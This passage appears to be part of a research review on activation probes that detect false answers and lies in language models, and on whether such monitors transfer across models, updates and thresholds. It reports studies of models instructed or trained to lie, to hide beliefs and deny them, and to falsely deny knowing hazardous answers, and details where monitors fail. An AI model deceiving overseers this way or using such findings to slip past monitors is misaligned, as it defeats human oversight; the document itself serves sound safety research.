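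The scores also measure something narrower than truth, because each example includes a passage or an image and the correct answer is the one that agrees with it. In one dataset, some passages contradict the image by design, and the text-only models get credit for following the passage. A head could score well by checking whether the answer matches the context, without representing whether either is true.

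For these reasons, the correlation of 0.10 does not contradict Alpman and Altun's finding that truth probes keep most of their above-chance performance between model families. Their method allowed a direction to correspond to any direction in the target model, while Choi and colleagues required it to be in the head with the same number. The results within families are more convincing, but they show that a chat model inherits its base model's truth representation, which is not evidence that separately trained models arrive at the same one.

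### Experiments that could separate the causes

None of these studies trained models on deliberately different data and then tested whether they share a representation of truth. Joshi and colleagues varied the data but did not transfer probes between the resulting models. Zhou and colleagues compared models trained on very different data but did not test their representations of truth. The studies that transferred truth probes used existing models, which differ in data, architecture and fine-tuning at once.

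Researchers could separate these causes by training small models on invented facts. For example, they could put the same false sentences into two corpora, grouped into unreliable documents in one and scattered at random in the other. If Ravfogel and colleagues' explanation is right, the model trained on the grouped corpus should develop a much stronger truth signal. If both models developed equally strong signals, something other than the clustering of falsehoods would have to be producing them.

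Another pair of corpora could differ on particular facts, such as which country most documents place an invented city in. Researchers could fit a map between the two models' representations on text that never mentions the city, then use it to apply the first model's truth probe to the second. If the probe's classifications of statements about the city matched the second corpus, the models would share a direction for what each has learned to treat as true. Unlike disagreements between existing models, disagreements created this way would have a known cause, and researchers could produce as many as they needed.

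Both tests would need several copies of each model, trained from different random initializations, because a drop in probe accuracy between models trained on different corpora means little unless it is larger than the drop between copies. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, researchers could train several chat models from one base model, each with a different reward, and repeat this with a second base model. If probes transferred well between the two base models but poorly between their chat versions, fine-tuning would be the likely cause.

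## What sharing and its limits mean for monitors that work on many models

A developer who wants to flag false answers from several language models can transfer one truth probe to each model, train a shared detector with a small adapter for each model, or use one fixed model to check what the others write. Only the first approach requires the models' truth directions to correspond.

### Three designs

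| Design | What the models must share | What a new model requires |
|---|---|---|
| One probe carried to each model | Corresponding truth directions | A pass over unlabelled text |
| A shared core with an adapter for each model | A readable signal of correctness that an adapter can put into a common form | Labelled answers |
| One fixed model that reads the others' text | Nothing internal, but the fixed model must know the facts | A second model's pass over every answer |

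Carrying a probe over to a new model takes little storage or compute. In Alpman and Altun's version, the map and the probe combine into a single vector, which takes 16 KB to store and one dot product to apply. Bakker and Louizos's all-layer method, which uses anchors, needs more of both. When Alpman and Altun ran it, it stored 148 MB of anchor activations and took about 7 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor. Neither method uses labels from the new model, so neither can detect when transfer fails. For example, probes for mathematical correctness fell almost to chance on GPT-OSS-20B, and finding this out required labelled solutions from that model.

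Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Probes*, built a detector called ACT-ViT around a shared core. A model's activations on an answer form a grid, with a row for each layer, a column for each token and a vector in every cell. ACT-ViT shrinks the grid to 8 rows and 100 columns by keeping the largest values in each region. If $A_M$ is the smaller grid for model $M$, the adapter is a matrix $W_M$ that converts every vector to a standard length:

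$$A_M \;\mapsto\; A_M W_M .$$

A network modelled on image classifiers then uses the grid to estimate whether the answer is correct. Each language model has its own $W_M$, but all use the same network.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on five datasets, which covered trivia, film roles, film reviews, and questions with and without a supporting passage. Averaging their results over the 15 combinations gives:

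| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best linear probe, trained on the same model and dataset | 0.825 |
| ACT-ViT trained on the same model and dataset only | 0.844 |
| ACT-ViT trained on all 15 combinations | 0.855 |
| Core trained on the other two models, new adapter for the third | 0.847 |

Most of ACT-ViT's improvement over linear probes comes from reading many layers and tokens, since it is already present when the detector is trained on a single model. Training on all the models and datasets adds about 0.011, and some of that may come from the same model's other datasets. When the core was trained only on the other two models, ACT-ViT did about as well as when the whole detector was trained on the target model, so the core had learned something useful for a model it had never processed.

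Successful transfer with a new adapter trained on the target model's labelled answers is weaker evidence of sharing than successful transfer without labels. The adapter can learn to map any signal of correctness in the target onto inputs the core responds to, just as a connecting layer can when it is trained on a stitched model's output. Training adapters for a core with random weights would show how much the core itself contributes.

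The shared core may reduce the number of labels a monitor needs. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, ACT-ViT needed about 1,000 labelled answers from Mistral-7B to beat a linear probe trained on 10,000. But it had already learned from Mistral's answers to the other four datasets, so this measures the saving on a new task, not a new model. Sharma and colleagues later tested ACT-ViT on TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 0.85 on new questions and 0.79 when separating right from wrong answers to the same question, and their own detector, LOTUS, did better.

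Putting activations from different models into a common format is not enough to make a monitor work across them. *ActMap* (2026) condenses activations into a grid of the same size for every model, and its classifier worked well on the tasks and models it was trained on. But the paper reports that the classifier's decision boundaries do not yet align across tasks, models or model sizes. This is unsurprising if each position in the grid depends on a model's own arbitrary coordinates.

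The remaining design avoids the problem by reading only one model's activations, even when another model wrote the text. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. They trained each detector on the activations of one of five models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and also made small changes to that model's weights. They then ran every detector on answers written by the other models. AUROC was typically within 0.02–0.04 of the detector's score on its own model's answers. Detectors built on larger models did better, and answers from larger models were harder to check, perhaps because they contained correct facts that the smaller models had not learned.

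Obeso and colleagues conclude that their probes mostly detect features of factuality that do not depend on the model. But their result is weak evidence for shared representations. The reading model processes the text itself and applies its own knowledge, so it could succeed even if it had no internal representation in common with the model that wrote the text. The experiment does show that a monitor can find most invented details without the writing model's activations, although a second model has to process every answer.

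### What transfer saves

Transferring a probe to a new model is worthwhile only if it takes less work than the labelling it replaces. In Alpman and Altun's tests, it saved only about 21 labels on TruthfulQA, or 27 with several source models. The savings on their other tasks were also low. A probe from one source model saved at most 4 labels for recognizing unsafe prompts and 57 for recognizing hard mathematics problems, although averaging several sources raised the second figure above 64. They also used the transferred direction as a starting point for a probe trained on a few target labels, but this met their standard for success on only one of four tasks, TruthfulQA with 16 labels.

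Checking the transferred probe takes more labels than replacing it. Suppose its true recall, the share of false answers it catches, is 80%, and a developer wants to estimate this to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. The number of false answers needed is given by

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{n}} = 0.10, \qquad n\approx 61 .$$

A native probe needs the same check, so transferring a probe instead saves only about 21 training labels if the developer validates it. Without the check, the developer can't tell whether the transfer failed.

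Some labels take much more work to produce than a verdict on a short answer. Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet label every name, date and citation by searching the web. Even so, its labels matched a human annotator's only 84% of the time in a sample of 50. In a separate test with planted errors, the procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered details.

Expensive labels are often reusable across models. Whether a citation exists does not depend on which model processes it, so a developer can run the labelled text through a new model and train a probe on that model's own activations without labelling anything again. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on Mistral-Small-24B using labelled answers that Llama-3.1-8B had written, and its AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a probe trained on Mistral's own answers. This method does not require the models' internal representations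 to match, because the models share only the labelled text.

Developers cannot reuse labels across models when those labels depend on a model's behaviour, such as whether it gave in to a user or said something it believed to be false. Transfer between models would be most valuable for tasks that need these labels, but it has been weaker on them, as in Alpman and Altun's test of sycophancy.

### Setting the threshold

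AUROC depends only on the order of a probe's scores, but a working monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Suppose a monitor's scores for true answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for false answers follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. Its AUROC is 0.92, and a threshold of 1.645 produces false alarms on 5% of true answers and catches 64% of false ones. If every score is 1 higher on a second model, AUROC is still 0.92, but the same threshold produces false alarms on 26% of true answers.

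The text a monitor processes can cause the same problem. Alpman and Altun set a threshold to give false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts from one dataset, then used it on XSTest, where many safe prompts resemble unsafe ones. The transferred probe raised false alarms on 31% of the safe prompts and the native probe on 27%, so most of the error came from the change of dataset rather than the change of model.

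When they set thresholds on safe prompts from XSTest itself, every method produced close to 5% false alarms on the remaining safe prompts, as it should. The methods differed in how many unsafe prompts they caught:

| Probe | Recall at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Native, mean-difference | 86% |
| Transferred, mean-difference | 81% |
| Transferred, logistic | 51% |
| Transferred through all-layer anchors, mean-difference | 41% |
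| Transferred through all-layer anchors, logistic | 6% |

The transferred logistic probe had an AUROC of about 0.9, compared with 0.97 for the transferred mean-difference probe. That seemingly modest gap reduced recall by 30 percentage points.

Even a good recall can produce mostly false alarms if the target is rare. If $\pi$ is the share of cases that deserve an alarm, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

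$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose a truth monitor had the 81% recall and 5% false-alarm rate measured on unsafe prompts, and 1% of answers were false. Among 10,000 answers, it would catch 81 of the 100 false ones and raise 495 false alarms, so about 14% of its alarms would be correct. A native probe with 86% recall and the same false-alarm rate would raise this only to about 15%. When false answers are this rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the recall lost in transfer.

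Truth probes would probably do worse. Alpman and Altun's transferred probes reached an AUROC of 0.82 on TruthfulQA. If the scores for true and false answers follow bell curves with the same spread, a probe with that AUROC would catch only about 36% of false answers while wrongly flagging 5% of true ones. If 1% of answers were false, about 7% of its alarms would be right. On a weaker model that answered a fifth of questions wrongly, 64% would be right. A monitor with the same error rates on both models could therefore be useful on one and nearly useless on the other because the other makes fewer mistakes.

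The threshold for a truth monitor is also harder to set than the threshold for a monitor that flags unsafe prompts. Most ordinary prompts are harmless, so a developer can get a good estimate of an unsafe-prompt monitor's false alarm rate from a sample of traffic. A sample of answers contains an unknown number of false ones, which the developer has to find and remove before estimating a truth monitor's false alarm rate. Obeso and colleagues' best detector for Llama-3.3-70B caught 72% of invented details with a 10% false alarm rate, which they judge insufficient for practical use. When they had models withhold answers that the detector flagged, a meaningful reduction in hallucinations meant losing about half of the correct answers.

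### Factual errors and lies

Catching false answers is a different task from catching lies. Studies of lie detection usually define a lie as a statement the model believes is false. If a truth direction tracks what a model treats as true, it might catch a lie but would miss an honest mistake. A monitor that compares answers with outside evidence would flag both, without distinguishing between them.

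Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models, divided into seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) summarizes the original results and adds new detectors. The benchmark's probes were near chance on most of the datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it can answer it. The benchmark's probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies, far below chance. A probe trained in the same way on a middle layer ranked them well but detected none of them at the 1% threshold.

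These denials also limit what a second model can detect. The sentence "I do not know the answer" can be a lie or an honest reply, so a monitor needs information beyond the text about whether the model that wrote it could have answered. Al Zami and colleagues looked for this information by comparing each model's activations on questions it could answer and on questions nobody could, with the same scripted denial after every question. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth.

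They also built a direction from role-play by subtracting the average activation of honest characters from that of deceptive ones. In three models, it ranked lies across the benchmark better than probes trained on a single dataset, but it failed on Qwen. They computed the direction separately in each model, so a poor mapping between models did not cause the failure. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors they tested caught half of the lies on any model.

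In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) studied how lie detection changes with a model's capability. They instructed 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia the models knew. They tested four detectors: two activation probes, a classifier based on the probabilities of answers to unrelated questions, and another language model that judged the tested model's written reasoning. All four worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71.

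Cooney and colleagues found evidence that lies become easier to detect as models improve. But they trained the probes and the classifier separately for each model, so this could be true even if every model represents lies differently.

The second part of the study used 13 models that the researchers had trained to conceal something. Some of them, for example, assumed that the user was a woman and chose grammatical forms accordingly, but denied having any such belief when asked. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell sharply:

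| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The model that judged written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars, partly because Cooney and colleagues kept only examples where the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning. They needed a check like this because a model trained to say false things may come to believe them. They surveyed seven families of trained liars from earlier research and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

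The threshold contributed to the drop. The probe on the answer had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained liars, meaning it ranked a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time, but its balanced accuracy was near chance. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how an earlier, widely cited study had set its threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught at a 1% false alarm rate from at least 96% to 73%.

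Detectors can work better on some model families than on others, even when every model has its own detector. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used lie detectors to decide which of a model's answers an expensive, reliable reviewer should examine during training. When they trained and tested a detector on the same kind of conversation, it caught 90% of deceptive answers with under 3% false alarms in models above 1 billion parameters. They then trained detectors on a dataset in which models face pressure to deceive, and tested them on the original conversations. At the same 90% catch rate, false alarms rose to over 30% for the Qwen models and increased less for the Llama models.

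The source of the training text mattered too. Detectors trained on answers written by people or stronger models did badly on answers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote itself. At high recall, they flagged more than half of its truthful answers. This seems to conflict with Obeso and colleagues' finding that training on another model's text makes almost no difference, but they measured AUROC, which can change little even when false alarms rise a lot. The answers Hollinsworth and colleagues took from people and stronger models were also unusually short, so the detectors may have been responding to a change in style.

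The difference between Llama and Qwen is a practical problem for a monitor meant to cover several model families. A developer who has checked a threshold on Llama still knows little about how many false alarms it will produce on Qwen. The detectors' worse performance on Qwen remains unexplained.

### After a model update

Monitors also have to work on new versions of the same model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, updated the models in twelve ways, and applied the probes unchanged. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts the model should refuse.

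Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, did little damage to the probes, lowering AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning caused a drop of that size in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method, and left the probe with an AUROC below 0.70 in about 14% of cases. Large drops occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but only 8% for probes that detect prompts the model should refuse.

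Here too, AUROC understated the practical loss. For the probes that detected harmful requests, the median drop in AUROC was 0.024, but the share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

Fine-tuning had mostly moved the signals rather than erasing them, since new probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. Duan also realigned the updated model's activations with the original's without using labels, which repaired all 111 damaged cases in a further test. Bakker and Louizos found that anchored probes degraded less after updates than ordinary ones, plausibly because the anchors' activations shift along with the model's other activations.

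Shared representations are therefore more promising for transferring monitors between versions of one model than between different companies' models. The two versions begin with nearly the same weights, so a simple correction can remove much of the mismatch between their representations. However, Duan did not test truth probes, and Ying and colleagues found that post-training changes how well these probes detect sycophantic lies. Developers should retest a truth monitor after fine-tuning, even if realignment appears to have worked.

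### One monitor or several

If truth representations were identical in every model, a probe would make the same kinds of mistake on all of them. If it labeled a false claim as true on one model because the claim sounded familiar, it would probably do the same on the others. Repairs would also be easier, since developers could fix the probe once and use the fixed version on every model.

Separate monitors can check each other only if they make different mistakes. If two monitors each miss 19% of false answers, and their misses are as correlated as the mistakes of truth probes in Gorbett and colleagues' study, about 8% of false answers will get past both. That is well below the 19% that two copies of one monitor would miss. But flagging an answer when either monitor raises an alarm also adds false alarms. If each monitor has a 5% false alarm rate, the pair would flag between 5% and 10% of true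 answers, so a fair comparison with a single monitor requires adjusting both thresholds.

Differences between models are useful, but they provide limited protection because separately trained models learn many of the same misconceptions. A monitor that uses different evidence, such as a web search, would probably be a more independent check than another probe. But it could not detect whether a model is lying, so developers would still need access to the model's activations.

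Current evidence gives only weak support for relying on a single truth probe transferred between models. Training a separate probe on each model takes few labels and keeps the probes somewhat independent. A transferred probe makes more sense when the original labelled text is unavailable, or as a temporary monitor while a developer collects labels on the new model.

### How AI companies use these monitors

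False alarms do less harm if developers use a probe only as a first filter. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models acting as monitors, using roughly a millionth of the computation. Probes need so little because they reuse activations that the monitored model has already produced.

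In the earlier example with 1% false answers, the probe with 81% recall flagged 576 answers out of 10,000. A slower monitor would need to examine only those. If it caught 90% of the false answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the true ones, and its errors were independent of the probe's, it would confirm about 73 false answers and wrongly flag about 25 true ones. About 75% of the final alarms would be right, compared with 14% for the probe alone. If both monitors tended to make the same mistakes, the improvement would be smaller.

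According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both developed systems in which a probe screens traffic and passes suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's probe reads all layers, covers both the user's request and the reply, and focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google DeepMind's probe reads one middle layer, covers only the request, and focuses on cyberattacks. Both systems detect misuse by people, not lies or factual errors by the model, so their success is not evidence that a truth monitor would work equally well.

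Anthropic is increasingly interested in monitoring models' internal activity. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that its interpretability team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

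This trend makes Cooney and colleagues' results more worrying. Only one detector still worked well on their models trained to lie, and it depended on written reasoning. The activation probes that might replace it lost most of their accuracy even though each was trained on the model it monitored, so making probes work across models would not solve the problem.
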